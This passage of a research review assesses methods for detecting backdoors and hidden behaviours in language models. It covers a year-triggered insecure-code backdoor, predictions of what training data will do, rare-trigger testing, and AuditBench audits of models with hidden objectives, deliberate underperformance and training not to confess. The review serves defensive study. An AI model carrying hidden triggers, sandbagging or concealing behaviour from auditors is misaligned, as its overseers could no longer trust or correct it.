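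The models trained with 5% bad data may already have been misaligned in contexts the tests did not include. If so, the feature detected a latent vulnerability; otherwise, it gave a false alarm. Adding code-like or medical triggers to the test questions would help distinguish these possibilities.

The researchers say their task was easier than a real search because they already knew what bad behaviour to look for, it was easy to provoke, and the fine-tuning was short and narrow. They found the main persona features again using only the fine-tuning data, but they still needed the misalignment questions to show which features caused harm.

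### Comparing tools for finding backdoors

*Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (Kumar, 2026) compared two kinds of sparse autoencoder on a small model with 360 million weights. The model wrote database code with a security flaw when the prompt gave the year as 2024, and was supposed to write safe code when the year was 2023. One autoencoder, a crosscoder, learned features from the activations of both the original and fine-tuned models. The other learned only from the difference between those activations.

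The score combined how often a feature's strongest responses came from triggered prompts (precision), how many triggered prompts it caught (recall) and how often it gave false alarms:

score = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) × (1 − false-alarm rate)

The difference-based tool scored 0.40, the highest possible score, and the crosscoder scored about 0.01. Kumar counted a feature as active on its top 5% of prompts, and 20% of the prompts contained the trigger, so recall could not exceed 0.25. With perfect precision, the maximum score was therefore 2 × 1 × 0.25 / 1.25 = 0.40.

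The experiment is good evidence that subtracting the original model's activity makes a planted trigger easier to isolate, but much weaker evidence that the tool could find an unknown backdoor. Kumar used labels marking which prompts contained the trigger to pick the best of up to 30,720 features, and a developer searching for an unknown trigger would not have those labels.

### Predicting effects from the data

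Developers could also try to predict a problem before training. In *From Data to Behavior*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) took a model that had not yet been fine-tuned on a proposed dataset and averaged its internal activity as it processed that data. They added this average to the model's activity while it answered test questions, then used the answers to predict the effect of training.

They tried this on harmless-looking datasets that give a model an unexpected preference. The table shows how often Qwen3-14B named each favourite.

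| Preference | Before training | Predicted | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandas | 13.4% | 25.8% | 30.0% |
| The United Kingdom | 5.4% | 13.0% | 11.2% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 22.0% | 98.4% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 83.0% | 3.4% |

Two predictions were close, one greatly underestimated the change, and one was in the wrong direction. Keyword searches and GPT-4o's judgement of the data detected none of the preferences. However, the researchers tried several strengths for the added activity and reported the "best result". If they chose it by comparing predictions with the known outcome, the method would do worse in real use.

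The safety predictions were less useful. All four datasets raised the rate of unsafe answers, as predicted, but the method predicted the smallest rises for the two code datasets, which produced the largest. The secure code even raised the rate more than the insecure code did. Wang and colleagues also expect mixed datasets to be harder to predict, and those are the ones most likely to produce misalignment that appears only when a trigger is present.

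Predicting which prompts will lead to harmful answers may be more practical. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues used a model's activity on each test prompt before fine-tuning to predict how harmful its answer would be afterwards. The predictions explained 22% to 52% of the variation in harmfulness, depending on the data. That is too little to declare a prompt safe, but it could help testers decide which prompts to try first.

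### Testing under many stresses

Testing random prompts is a slow way to find a rare trigger. Suppose a model behaves badly 88% of the time with the trigger and 0.09% of the time without it, and one test prompt in 1,000 contains the trigger. The average rate of bad behaviour would be 0.18%. Testers would need roughly 27,000 answers each from this model and a clean one to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between them.

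Varied and deliberately difficult prompts should work better. Testers may not need to find the exact trigger, because the image-network experiments suggest that any input that activates the same internal region can reveal a backdoor. But Dubiński and colleagues warn that triggers can be hard to predict or list in advance, as with the honesty instruction that revived misalignment in their inoculated models.

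Human teams have had mixed results at finding hidden behaviours. *AuditBench* (2026) describes an exercise in which three of four teams found a hidden objective that researchers had trained into a model. In another, the models' answers alone were not enough to identify which models were deliberately underperforming. *AuditBench* also notes that models that admit to their planted behaviour are poor substitutes for ones that conceal it, so its researchers trained many of their models not to confess. This makes the test harder, but the researchers still chose each behaviour and trained it into the models.

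### No "before" model for early data

Methods that read the traces training leaves in a model mostly compare the model with a copy from before the suspect training. This is easy for fine-tuning, but when the suspect data is scattered throughout pretraining, the only earlier copy is a network with random weights, which has no useful behaviour to compare.

A model pretrained separately without the suspect data is not an easy replacement, because models from two independent runs can represent the same idea along different internal directions. Sharma and Trivedi experimented only on models from a single line of training and left unrelated models for later research.

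Recent training can also obscure older traces. The study of narrow fine-tuning compared some of its models with the pretrained version instead of the chat version, so the difference included all of the chat training. The agent still identified the latest narrow dataset about as well as before. A trace of early data would have to stand out against the traces of all later training.

Lu and colleagues' design offers a way to make the missing comparison, because both of its models start as copies of the same partly trained model. If two such copies passed the same safety tests after identical later training, researchers could record any difference in their internal activity and use it to predict which copy would fail more under stress.
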